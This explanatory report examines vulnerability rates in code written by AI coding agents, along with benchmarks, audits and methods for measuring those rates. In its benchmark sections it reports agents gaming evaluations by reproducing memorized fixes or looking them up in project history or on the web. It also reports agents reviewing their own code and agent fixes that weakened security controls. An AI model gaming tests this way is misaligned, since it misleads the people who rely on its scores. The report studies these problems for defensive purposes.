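# Security and defect rates of AI-generated code under different kinds of supervision

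## What supervision of AI-written code consists of

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and revise its work until it has finished a programming task. Earlier AI coding tools mostly completed the line or function that someone was typing. An agent starts from a description, such as a bug report or a feature request, and can deliver the whole change to the program. Some people run the changed program and publish it if it appears to work. Others give the agent written rules, restrict the commands it may run, put its code through tests and scanners that can block it, and have a colleague read the result.

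A supervision regime is the set of rules, permissions, automatic checks and reviews that an agent's change must pass before anyone uses it. Regimes differ in the resources they require and in what they catch. Almost any regime will reveal a fault that crashes the program, but one that only an attacker would look for can get through several checks.

### From request to release

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. The harness, the software around the model (such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor), sends the model the task description and a record of everything so far. It then searches the model's answer for tool requests, such as opening a file or running the test suite. If a tool is sensitive, the harness may ask the user for permission before running it. The harness runs the tools, adds their results to the record and sends the updated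 record back to the model. The loop ends when the model's answer marks the task as complete.

Users can skip the permission step by setting the harness to accept every request automatically. Robbes and colleagues remark that this suits either very trusting users or careful ones who have extensive tests and a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command can do little damage.

The loop is part of an ordinary software development process. Developers keep their code in a repository, which stores each saved change as a commit. A pull request proposes a change to the repository, merging adds it to the main version, and a release makes that version available to users.

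| Stage | What happens | What can act here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | A person describes the task in plain language | The wording of the request; a rules file that the harness adds to it |
| Reading the repository | The agent searches for the code that bears on the task | Limits on which files and outside sources the agent may read |
| Editing | The agent writes or changes code, often in several files | The rules file; a person who approves each edit |
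| Running commands | The agent installs packages, runs tests and revises its work | Permission prompts; a sandbox; failing tests, which send the agent back to editing |
| Pull request | The agent submits the finished change | Tests, scanners, and a reviewer, who may be a person or another model |
| Merge | The change joins the main version | A gate, which holds the change until the required checks and approvals are in |
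| Release | The team builds the software and publishes it | Checks on the finished package |

A rules file is a text file in the repository, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions on how to work there. It influences what the model writes but cannot enforce its instructions, whereas a gate blocks any change that fails its checks. Teams put very different amounts of work into these files. Of the projects in which Robbes and colleagues found files that configure or guide an agent, 52.0% had only one such file, 21.8% had never changed what they first added, and 12.4% had more than 1,000 lines.

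Release needs a separate check because the published package can contain things that no reviewer saw in the pull request. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code that included a source map, a debugging file containing the product's full original code, roughly 512,000 lines. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) traces the leak to a missing or incomplete packaging rule, aggravated by a known bug in a build tool. The leak did not come from an error in the application code, and the source map was a legitimate build output, so a check at commit time would have missed the problem. Xie wrote a scanner that runs between build and publication and tested it on eight small artificial projects. It blocked the seven with planted flaws and passed the clean one. This is weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on real projects, because Xie both planted the flaws and designed the tool to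 find them, but the leak itself is reason enough to check at this stage.

Regimes can also be described by what the human still approves. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels. At level 0 the programmer accepts or rejects each suggested line, and at level 1 decides whether to copy each fragment into the project. At level 2 the tool edits several files, and the programmer approves each set of edits as a diff, a display of which lines changed. At level 3 the agent runs commands, and the person approves individual commands or only the risky ones. At level 4 the person sees the finished outcome, such as a pull request or a running application. At level 5 the agent starts tasks on its own, and people approve only its policies and the exceptions.

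Jha and colleagues put the important security thresholds at levels 3 and 4. From level 3 on, a mistake can affect the developer's machine as well as the code, and from level 4 on it can reach shared systems before anyone has checked the tool's work. The levels describe how a tool is used, so the same product can run at level 2 in the morning and level 4 overnight. An outsider therefore can't learn much from the product's name about how closely anyone supervised the code.

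### Unreviewed generation and the constrained agent

In February 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy posted a description of what he called "vibe coding", in which one can "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy accepted every edit without reading the diffs and pasted error messages back to the model without comment. When a bug persisted, he asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". It would count as level 2 on the scale of Jha and colleagues, since the tool showed each set of edits and waited for approval, but an approval step provides little supervision if the person always accepts.

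People then began using the term for much more than Karpathy had described, and Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year for 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, keeps the narrow meaning of building an application by prompting a model and trying out the result, without looking at any of the code. It proposes "agentic programming" for the work of people who let models write all their code but review it and care about its structure. Jha and colleagues, by contrast, apply "vibe coding" to any development led by natural language, regardless of how much the code is reviewed.

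The wide sense is nearly useless for comparing defect rates, because it groups people who read every line with people who read none. Unreviewed generation is the narrow sense, in which a person describes what they want and accepts code that appears to work, without reading it closely. There is still one check, since someone tries the program. How much that check misses has to be measured, but an audit that Jha and colleagues cite found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 vibe-coded applications.

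A constrained agent works under written rules, limited permissions and automatic checks that can block its change. Human review is a separate control. A team can add or leave out each of these controls independently, so two regimes with the same label may have almost no controls in common. For example, one team may run a strict scanner and have nobody read the code, while another reads all the code but lets the agent run any command on a laptop that stores passwords.

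Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) examined 268 merged agent pull requests from July 30 to August 28, 2026, excluding small personal repositories. A person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. Nearly all of the Copilot agent's pull requests had been reviewed by a person, while most of those from Codex and Devin, two other agents, had not. The sample is small once divided by agent, and a pull request without a human reviewer may still have passed strict automatic tests.

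Even when a team says it reviews agents' code, the reviewer may be the agent that wrote it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review code those agents wrote, and only 14% said they had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

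### An invoice page under both regimes

Suppose a company with an online shop asks an agent to add a page where customers can download their invoices. The agent finds the existing login code and the table of invoices, and writes a page that lists the signed-in customer's invoices with a link for each. One link ends in `/invoices/1041`. When the customer clicks it, the server must do roughly this:

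```
invoice = find_invoice(1041)
if invoice.customer != signed_in_customer: refuse
send_file(invoice)
```

Without the second line, the page still works for honest users, because it lists only their own invoices and they click only on what it lists. But any signed-in customer can change 1041 to 1042 in the browser's address bar and get another customer's invoice, including a name, an address and a list of purchases. A short script could collect every invoice.

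Under unreviewed generation, the person who asked for the page signs in, sees a list of invoices, and downloads and opens one. The page does what they wanted, so they publish it. Karpathy's method of pasting error messages back to the model doesn't help, because the missing line produces no error message. To find the flaw, the person would have to test the page as an attacker would, or read the code and know what should be there.

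The constrained agent works under several controls on the same task, and they differ in how much they help. A rules file might include an instruction to confirm ownership before returning any customer's record, which makes the agent more likely to add the ownership check but doesn't guarantee it. Limited permissions might restrict the agent to invented customers, which protects the real invoices while it works, but it can still omit the check. An ordinary test that signs in and downloads an invoice passes with or without the check. A test that signs in as one customer, requests another's invoice and expects a refusal fails until the check is there. If that test is part of a gate, nobody can merge the page before it passes.

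This flaw is harder for scanners to detect than many others. Static analysis searches code for known bad patterns without running it, but this flaw is a missing comparison. The comparison is needed because invoices are private, and the same three lines without it would be fine for a public price list. A team can write its own scanner rule, such as requiring every page that returns customer data to call a particular ownership function, but someone has to think of the rule first. A human reviewer may notice the omission by asking who is allowed to open the link, though a reviewer rushing through forty files may not ask.

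So the flaw can reach customers under the second regime too, if the controls in place do not detect it.

### Names for flaws and their consequences

A defect is any fault in the code, and a vulnerability is a defect that lets someone do something the system should prevent. An invoice page that shows dates in the wrong format has a defect but not a vulnerability, whereas the missing ownership check is a vulnerability. The total number of defects and the number of vulnerabilities can move in opposite directions, because a change that makes the code work better for honest users may not make it any safer against attackers.

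Security specialists classify weaknesses using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. The invoice flaw fits CWE-639, which covers users accessing another person's data by changing an identifier such as the invoice number. It would also fit the broader CWE-862, missing authorization. Two tools can therefore report the same flaw under different CWE numbers, which matters when adding up their results by type.

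A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbered public record of one vulnerability in one product. The records are mainly for people who have installed a product and need to know when to update it. A flaw in a shop's own website, which only the shop runs, rarely gets one. The shop can repair the invoice page, or suffer a breach through it, without a CVE, so a low CVE count is weak evidence that in-house applications are safe.

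The OWASP Top 10 lists the most serious kinds of risk in web applications. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit, revises it every few years. Each entry is a broad category covering many CWE types. Broken access control, which includes the invoice flaw, ranked first in both the 2021 and 2025 editions.

Technical debt means properties of code, such as complexity and duplication, that do no harm when the code is merged but make later changes slower or riskier. If the agent writes the download code three times, for invoices, receipts and credit notes, with a correct ownership check in each, the code has no defect. But if the company later decides that an employee who leaves a business customer should lose access to that customer's documents, someone has to change the check in all three places, and any copy they miss becomes a vulnerability.

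### How much code agents write

GitHub, the largest host of code repositories, counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's first draft. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the count measures pull requests, not lines of code, and that GitHub treats it as a minimum because it covers only agents the company can detect. About 87% of the agent-drafted pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

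Outside estimates based only on public work are lower than GitHub's own figure. Amplifying found an agent's mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests in a sample that ran to the end of November. Its separate figure for October, across 32 programming languages, was 30.1%, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the sampling. Private repositories and agents that leave no public mark probably explain part of the gap between these estimates and GitHub's.

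Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in 22.20% of 128,018 GitHub projects as of February 21, 2026. They searched for 63 agents in active projects that had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. In 15,467 projects they found agent files, or instructions to keep such files out of the repository. Another 12,951 had no such files but did have commits or pull requests that bore an agent's mark.

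Their high estimate also counts projects that use agents but show neither trace. Only 61.03% of the projects with agent files had visible agent commits. If the same proportion holds for agent-using projects without files, the 12,951 identified by commits alone are 61.03% of the real number, about 21,220, and the total rises to 28.66%. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation. Both estimates predate most of the jump that GitHub recorded between March and September.

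Knowing that a project uses agents is little help in estimating how much of its code they write. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found declared AI involvement in 5.32% of July 2026 commits across 5,682 repositories behind the most heavily used open-source packages, up from 0.48% the previous August. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Both figures can be right, because the first counts only openly declared commits in public packages and the second is a company's own estimate for its private code.

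The size of a change also matters for supervision. In the projects that Robbes and colleagues studied, the median commit made with an agent's help added 31 lines, compared with 11 for commits attributed to humans alone. The human group includes some agent code, because developers can switch off the marks that agents leave, and the method then attributes the agent's work to the developer. The same is true of any comparison of "AI" and "human" code that relies on such marks.

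## How to measure a defect rate and read a published one

A defect rate is a fraction, and published rates for AI-written code rarely use the same denominator. Some researchers divide by the number of short exercises, others by the number of working solutions, proposed changes or whole applications. They also look for flaws in different ways and give the agents different work. As a result, published rates range from about 3% to 91%, even though they appear to measure the same thing.

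### Why 2.9% and 91% can both be true

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, tested more than 100 models. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reports that they passed on security in 56% of tasks, which leaves 44% with a flaw. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, calculated that 57% of one agent's working patches were insecure. The figure of 91% of applications comes from the audit in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), and the figure of 2.9% of pull requests comes from a study of 37,623 pull requests. Ong and Vikati (2026) used another unit, the exploit test, which is a scripted attack that either succeeds or fails. They had Claude Code and Codex build the same web application and ran 33 of these tests against the results.

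| Figure | Unit | Detection method | Choice of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 44% | Coding task given to a model | Static analysis | Exercises in which a known kind of flaw can occur |
| 57% | Working solution | Hidden security tests | Real code that once needed a security fix |
| 91% | Whole application | Audit by several AI agents, then validation of what they found | Real applications, picked for quality and identified as vibe-coded |
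| 2.9% | Pull request | Automatic checks | Proposed changes of all kinds |
| 4–8% or 25–27% | Exploit test | Confirmed exploit | One web application, built on two different frameworks |
| A count, not a percentage | Thousand lines of code | Usually pattern matching or static analysis | Usually whole repositories |

The gap between 2.9% and 91% could be explained just by counting vulnerabilities per change in one case and per application in the other. Suppose that 2.9% of changes introduce a vulnerability, each independently of the others. The probability that an application built from 82 such changes contains no vulnerability is 0.971^82, or about 9%, so about 91% of such applications would contain at least one. The two published figures come from different code and methods, so this isn't how the 91% arose, but they don't conflict.

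The choice of cases matters as much. A pull request that corrects a spelling mistake has almost no chance of adding a vulnerability, but it counts in the denominator just like one that rewrites the login page. Veracode's exercises leave out such changes. Even within security-sensitive work, the setting can change the result a lot. In Ong and Vikati's tests, both agents' code withstood 92–96% of the attacks when built on FastAPI, a Python web framework, and 73–75% when built on Next.js, a JavaScript one. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap to protections that FastAPI supplies automatically.

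Counting flaws per thousand lines corrects for the size of a change. Robbes and colleagues found that the median commit added 31 lines for agents and 11 for people. If both wrote exactly one flaw per thousand lines, about 3.1% of agent commits and 1.1% of human commits of those sizes would contain a flaw, so a comparison per commit would make the agents look almost three times as bad. But an agent that uses twice as many lines to do the same thing, with the same number of flaws, halves its rate per line.

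The simplest detection method is pattern matching on the text of the code. More thorough static analysis also follows data through the program, for example from a web form to a database query. Both raise false alarms. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 120 pieces of agent code that the scanner Semgrep had flagged. They judged 11.4% vulnerable, 39.0% risky under particular conditions and 49.6% harmless. A rate based on raw scanner alerts could therefore be about twice the true rate if the conditionally risky code counts as defective, or almost nine times the true rate if it doesn't.

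Hidden security tests, which the agent never sees, and confirmed exploits give few false alarms because someone has triggered the flaw. They miss every flaw for which nobody wrote a test. The scoring can also be wrong. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task from the imaging library Pillow in which the scoring program only checked whether the number of failed tests was within an allowance. The allowance was three and the patch failed two tests, so the program marked it secure, even though one of the two was the security test.

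### One run of Claude Fable 5.1

Haynes's 57% comes from Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents and publishes a ranking of them. The ranking uses SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects. Each task involves code that was once part of a security fix, but the agent isn't told this. The functional pass rate is the share of tasks where the agent's patch passes tests of what the code should do. The secure pass rate is the share where the patch also passes hidden security tests.

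In September 2026 the company reported on Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) explains that the ranking leaves out a few tasks whose security tests require details that hardly anyone would come up with independently. The published percentages imply that 179 tasks remained.

```
Tasks that count           179
Working patches            156    156/179 = 87.2%  functional pass rate
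Working and secure          67     67/179 = 37.4%  secure pass rate
                                   67/156 = 42.9%  secure share
Working but insecure        89     89/156 = 57.1%
                                   89/179 = 49.7%
```

For a team that merges whatever passes its functional tests, the relevant figure is 57.1%, the share of merged patches that would be insecure. The secure pass rate of 37.4% is more useful to a manager deciding whether to give such tasks to an agent at all. Someone could publish the remaining 62.6% as the share of "insecure" results, but that would include 23 tasks for which the agent was not credited with a working patch.

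The secure share can also mislead when reported alone. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model in the same harness, had a secure share of 43.9%, slightly above Fable 5.1's, but its secure pass rate was only 32.4%. Fable 5.1 took first place by completing more tasks, although its working patches were no more likely to be secure.

A patch counts as "secure" here if it passes the tests for one historical flaw. It may still contain others, so 37.4% is not the share of patches free of vulnerabilities.

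With 179 tasks, the secure pass rate has a 95% confidence interval (the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result) of about 31% to 45%. The 34.1% that Haynes reports for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex lies well inside it. A gap of three points between neighbours in the ranking is therefore weak evidence that one is safer. Both agents worked on the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would be more precise than comparing their totals.

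Repeating a run can also change the numbers. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* compares its own repetitions with the original SusVibes results. With Claude Sonnet 4, the SWE-agent harness fell from 61.0% to 55.0% functional and from 10.5% to 7.5% secure, while Claude Code hardly changed. Switching harnesses can have a larger effect. Compagna (2026) found in *Claude Fable 5, take two* that Claude Fable 5 reached a secure pass rate of 29% in Cursor and about 19% in Claude Code. A rate therefore applies to a model in a particular harness.

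Scores also change after publication. Compagna's *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (July 2026) reported a secure pass rate of 23.5% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Haynes's table in September listed 20.1%. Quoted scores should therefore include their dates.

### The missing human baseline

None of these percentages shows whether people would have done better. SusVibes has no human score to compare with the 37.4%, and its design makes one hard to produce. Its tasks come from past vulnerabilities, which people either wrote or left in place, so the historical human success rate on these tasks is close to zero.

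An invented example shows how much this selection can distort results. Suppose people carry out 1,000 tasks and introduce a vulnerability in 50, and a researcher builds a benchmark from those 50. An agent that completes 20 of them securely scores 40%, while the people score 0%. But the benchmark leaves out the other 950 tasks, where the agent might introduce 100 vulnerabilities and the people introduced none. The agent would then have introduced 130 vulnerabilities in total, compared with the people's 50, and its benchmark score would still be 40%.

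SecureVibeBench comes closer to comparing agents with people because it gives the agent the code a person was working on when they introduced the flaw. Chen and colleagues object that SusVibes starts from the version just before the fix, while the flaw usually entered the code earlier, during other work. To find when each flaw was introduced, they began with 4,993 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs from two public collections, OSS-Fuzz and ARVO, each with a program that triggers the flaw.

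Chen and colleagues first traced the lines that each fix changed back to the commits that might have introduced the vulnerability, which gave usable candidates for 1,632 vulnerabilities. They then ran the triggering program on three versions of the code. It had to trigger the vulnerability on the candidate commit, but not on the commit just before it or on the fixed version. Only 254 vulnerabilities met all three conditions. The researchers then removed those that lacked usable tests or scans, were overly complex or had faulty task descriptions, which left 105 tasks from 41 projects.

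The agent receives the code as it was before the person's commit, with a description of about 200 words. The description, which a language model wrote from the commit's records, doesn't mention security. The person's change averaged 42.5 lines, and the projects average 2,845 files. Chen and colleagues then check whether the agent's code behaves like the person's in the project's tests, whether the triggering program still works, and whether Semgrep raises any alert that it did not raise on the old code.

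The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code for 49 of the 105 tasks (46.7%) and code that was both working and secure for 25 (23.8%). About half of its working solutions therefore had the old flaw or a new alert. Claude Code and Codex matched or slightly beat it on working code, but not on secure code. These models are from 2025, so the 23.8% is a poor guide to current ones.

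In 25 cases the best agent did the job without the flaw that a person had introduced in the same situation, so agents don't simply repeat human errors. Agents also added problems of their own. But the benchmark includes only cases in which a person had introduced a flaw, and leaves out the commits in which people wrote similar code safely, so it can't show whether agents are more or less safe than people.

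Chen and colleagues make one direct comparison between agents and people. Of the agents' results, 4.9% were working solutions without the old flaw but with a new Semgrep alert. The figure fell to 2.6% when they counted only alerts that the person's version lacked. They take this as a sign that people introduce fewer issues. As described, however, the count leaves out alerts that the human code had and the agent's code lacked, and about half of such alerts are false.

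A proper baseline would need tasks that nobody chose for their outcome. People and agents would both do them, and the reviewers wouldn't know who wrote what.

### Fixes that the model remembers

Another problem with benchmarks made from public vulnerabilities is that the fixes are public too, so a model may have read them in training and can reproduce one without working out what was wrong. Endor Labs treats this as cheating, along with looking up the fix in the project's history or on the web. Compagna concedes that using remembered knowledge is legitimate in ordinary work, where human developers do it too.

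To detect solutions recalled from training, Endor Labs flags suspicious ones automatically and has a language model judge each one. The best evidence is material the agent could not have got from the task, such as a long comment copied word for word, a typing error from the original fix, or the CVE number of a vulnerability nobody had mentioned. Overly strict tasks, which the company leaves out of the ranking, serve as traps because an agent that passes one has probably seen the answer. In the June 2026 audit, Compagna counted 182 confirmed cases of cheating, 137 of them recall from training.

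Removing these solutions can reverse a ranking. Compagna gives both versions for three models in Claude Code:

| Model | Functional pass rate, recalled fixes kept | Removed | Secure pass rate, recalled fixes kept | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 93.9% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| Opus 5 | 92.2% | 73.7% | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Fable 5.0 | 77.1% | 60.3% | 31.8% | 19.6% |

Opus 5 leads on security if recalled fixes count, and Fable 5.1 leads if they don't. The percentages fit a denominator that stays at 179 even when recalled fixes are removed, so a recalled solution counts as a failure. Fable 5.1 got no credit for a working patch on 23 tasks, but on 12 of those it had produced one that Endor Labs disqualified.

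One could also drop the recalled tasks, on the view that they are not evidence either way. Fable 5.1 would then have 67 secure patches out of 167 tasks, or 40.1%, and Opus 5 would have 58 out of 146, or 39.7%. The five-point lead would shrink to 0.4 points.

The effect was larger in the November run of Fable 5.2. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company removed 63 recalled solutions. The removals probably explain most of the drop in the functional pass rate from 87.2% to 64.8%. The secure pass rate of 36.9% equals the one the ranking now lists for Fable 5.1, which is one solution fewer than in September if the denominator is still 179.

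They also distort the secure share, which rose 14 points, from 42.9% for Fable 5.2's predecessor in September to 56.9% for Fable 5.2, even though the secure pass rate did not change.

The scores with recall removed are the better guide for new code inside a company, where no published fix exists. They may still be too high, since a model can reproduce the idea of a memorized fix in different words.

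### Tracing public vulnerabilities back to AI tools

Benchmarks measure what agents do in a test, while Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced into released software.

The tracing starts from a security advisory and the commit that fixed the vulnerability. The Radar's software uses `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find where the faulty lines came from. It then searches that earlier commit for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. Finally, a language model examines the fix and the earlier commit and judges whether it caused the vulnerability.

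The latest counts on the Radar's page cover May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026. The group had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 CVEs to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reported that the monthly number of linked CVEs rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Agents were also writing more code in those months, so the rise doesn't show that their code was getting worse.

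Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, the AI-marked share of known vulnerabilities. Only 24% of the advisories, about 11,240, came with a fix that the software could trace, and counting only those would raise the share to 0.7%. Neither figure is a defect rate, which would require dividing by the amount of AI-written code, and the Radar doesn't measure that.

The numerator is also too small, because the Radar misses flaws when the AI tool leaves no mark, the developer deletes the marks, or the software is closed. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, called an earlier count of 74 a lower bound and gave OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, as an example. In *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao told The Register that OpenClaw had more than 300 security advisories and seemed to be largely vibe-coded, but most of the AI traces were gone and the group could confirm only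 around 20 cases.

The Radar can also err in the other direction. According to its method description, `git blame` can point to the wrong commit and the model can misjudge borderline cases. These errors are unlikely to outweigh the cases the Radar misses. A single project can also dominate the list. Five of the ten most recent entries on the page concerned OpenClaw.

A team can study the Radar's confirmed cases to see what kinds of mistakes get through. To get a defect rate, the team has to count its own changes.

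### Measuring a team's own rate

Suppose the company with the online shop wants to know how often an agent's change contains a vulnerability after passing all the company's current checks. The merged pull request is a sensible unit, because that is what the checks let through. The company should decide in advance what counts as a vulnerability and count a pull request once even if it contains three. It can also record the number of lines, in case two groups of changes differ in size.

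The company should draw the sample at random from a complete list of changes. If developers pick the changes they remember, they will pick the troublesome ones. Many changes can't do harm, so the company might limit the list to those that touch logins, customer data, payments or file access. It should then report that the result applies only to such changes.

A scanner can help reviewers find places to look, but an alert shouldn't count as a defect until someone has reproduced the problem with a test or a request. The reviewers should work from one checklist and, as far as possible, not know who or what wrote the code. To estimate how many flaws they miss, a colleague can plant ten known ones in copies of the code. If the reviewers find seven, the true rate is probably nearer to the measured rate divided by 0.7, provided that the planted flaws are about as hard to find as real ones.

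The right comparison group depends on the decision. A company choosing between two supervision regimes should compare them on the same kind of work, ideally assigning each task at random. Otherwise developers will send the risky tasks through the stricter regime and make it look worse than it is. To compare agents with people, the company should match changes by subject and size and ask developers whether they used an agent, because agent use is not always marked in the repository.

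Some flaws are found only in use, so each change also needs a follow-up period, say 90 days after the merge. The company should include only changes that have had the full 90 days. Otherwise, a group with many recent changes would look safer only because there had been less time to find its flaws.

Say that the company examines 40 agent changes and finds a vulnerability in six, a rate of 15%. With so few cases the interval matters more than the rate. The Wilson formula is suitable because it remains reliable for small samples and for rates near zero:

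```
n = 40    p = 6/40 = 0.15    z = 1.96 (for 95%)

centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)                     = 0.181
half-width = z × sqrt(p(1-p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)     = 0.110

interval   = 0.181 ± 0.110, or about 7% to 29%
```

The company's defect rate is probably between about 7% and 29%. If it had found no defects in the 40 changes, the rate could still be as high as about 7.5%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size.

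Suppose a comparison group of 40 changes under a stricter regime includes three with a vulnerability. The rate is 7.5%, half the looser regime's 15%, but the samples are too small to show that the stricter regime halves the risk. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 points in favour of the looser regime to 22 points in favour of the stricter one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 15% and 7.5%, the company would need about 280 changes in each group. It would need more if many of them came from the same developer or copied the same faulty function, because such cases repeat one mistake.

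Few teams merge that many sensitive changes in a quarter. A team can instead have the agent do the same tasks under both regimes and compare the results task by task. This removes differences in difficulty between tasks from the comparison, so a smaller sample is usually enough.

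## What goes wrong when nobody reviews the code

When nobody reviews AI-generated code, the only check on a program is that someone tries it. The most detailed evidence of what this check misses comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), an audit of live web applications and the source of the 91% figure.

### An audit of 200 live applications

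Public repositories have no label for unreviewed code, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces of two tools. Claude Code leaves a settings folder named `.claude/` in a project. Lovable, which builds a whole web application from a description, puts its name in the page header. The search returned 74,800 repositories. The researchers dropped the very small and very large ones, those with almost no documentation, and tutorials and other non-applications, which left 38,078.

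They then kept a repository only if an AI tool had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines. They recognized AI commits by the marks the tools leave, such as a co-author line. These criteria left 9,041 applications.

The 90% threshold is based on who wrote the code and doesn't show whether anyone reviewed it, so Deng and colleagues infer from the speed of the work that review was unlikely. The median application had 8,254 lines in 100 files, and the median time from first to last commit was 8.4 days. The inference is reasonable for most of the applications, but the sample probably includes some that a careful person reviewed. If review helps, the audit slightly understates the problem in unreviewed applications.

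Of the 9,041 applications, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The researchers drew 200 of the 984 at random. Two agents audited each application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. One was Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other was GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex. Most of their reports did not survive the checks that followed:

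| Step | Reports left |
| --- | --- |
| Four AI audits of each application | 11,150 |
| Merge duplicates and keep only flaws that an AI commit introduced | 2,125 |
| An agent traces each flaw through the code and tries a harmless attack on the live site | 1,287 |
| Two researchers independently confirm that an attacker could exploit it | 1,186 |

About 44% of the 2,125 distinct findings failed validation, so a count based on the AI auditors alone would have been much too high.

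To estimate how much the audit missed, two outside security researchers examined 20 applications without seeing the audit's results and found nothing new. Deng and colleagues derive a miss rate below 15% from this (three divided by 20). The 15% is an upper bound on the share of applications in which such reviewers would find something extra, not on the share of flaws missed. The audit method also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application. Juice Shop is an easier test than an unknown application because many of its flaws have been public for years, although some became public only after the models were trained.

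The final count was 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91.0% (95% confidence interval about 86% to 94%). Half of the affected applications had six or more. The researchers rated 18.47% of the flaws critical and 47.30% high. One flaw in a healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information, and another gave an attacker full control of its server.

The overall rate was 0.41 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, but smaller applications had higher rates. Applications of up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.13 vulnerabilities each, or 0.85 per thousand lines. The 24 applications above 20,000 lines averaged 12.38 each but only 0.22 per thousand lines, which pulls the overall rate down. A team with an application of 5,000 to 20,000 lines can expect a rate nearer 0.5 or 0.7.

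| OWASP category | Vulnerabilities | Share of all | Applications affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken access control | 339 | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection | 199 | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 9.4% | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 9.1% | 36.5% |
| Five other categories | 252 | 21.2% | 6.0% to 28.5% each |

Broken access control means a missing or incomplete check of what someone may see or do. In an injection flaw, the computer treats text from outside as instructions. In an authentication failure, the application does not reliably confirm who someone is. Of the 339 access control flaws, 261 were in code that runs on the server, which a person trying out the site in a browser never sees.

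Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only two tools and only open-source GitHub projects, and that Claude Code audited some applications it had written. They analyzed the Claude Code and Lovable projects separately and found similarly high rates in both.

The audit has no comparison group of applications written by people. OWASP's data show broken access control in 3.74% of tested applications, but Deng and colleagues warn that the two datasets differ too much in scope and method to compare that figure directly with the audit's 64%.

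### Eight ways a flaw gets in

For each flaw, two of the researchers separately read the code behind it, the commits that produced it and any nearby comments, then described how the flaw had arisen. Their descriptions fell into eight groups.

| How the flaw arose | Vulnerabilities | Share of all | Critical or high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody stated a security requirement | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
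| The design was meant for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
| A protection did not reach all the code | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
| A fix weakened a control | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
| A step was left to the user | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
| Temporary code stayed in place | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |
| The agent invented a technical fact | 13 | 1.1% | 62% (calculated from the totals) |
| The instructions were insecure | 9 | 0.8% | 100% |

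More than half of the flaws violated a requirement that nobody had stated. People who ask for a search page rarely add that it must treat the search text purely as text:

```
page.write("Results for " + search_text)            // vulnerable
page.write("Results for " + escape(search_text))    // safe
```

Both lines give the same result for an ordinary search. But an attacker can send someone a link in which the search text is a small program. The first line puts that program into the page, and the victim's browser runs it as part of the site. The program can then read what the victim sees there and act under the victim's name. This flaw is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. The `escape` function prevents it by converting the characters that would start a program into harmless ones. In an example from Deng and colleagues, an application wrote an outside service's response into its page without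 escaping it.

The same group includes passwords stored without hashing (one-way scrambling that hides the original) and permission checks that run only in the browser, where an attacker can skip them. The missing ownership check on the invoice page would also belong in this group.

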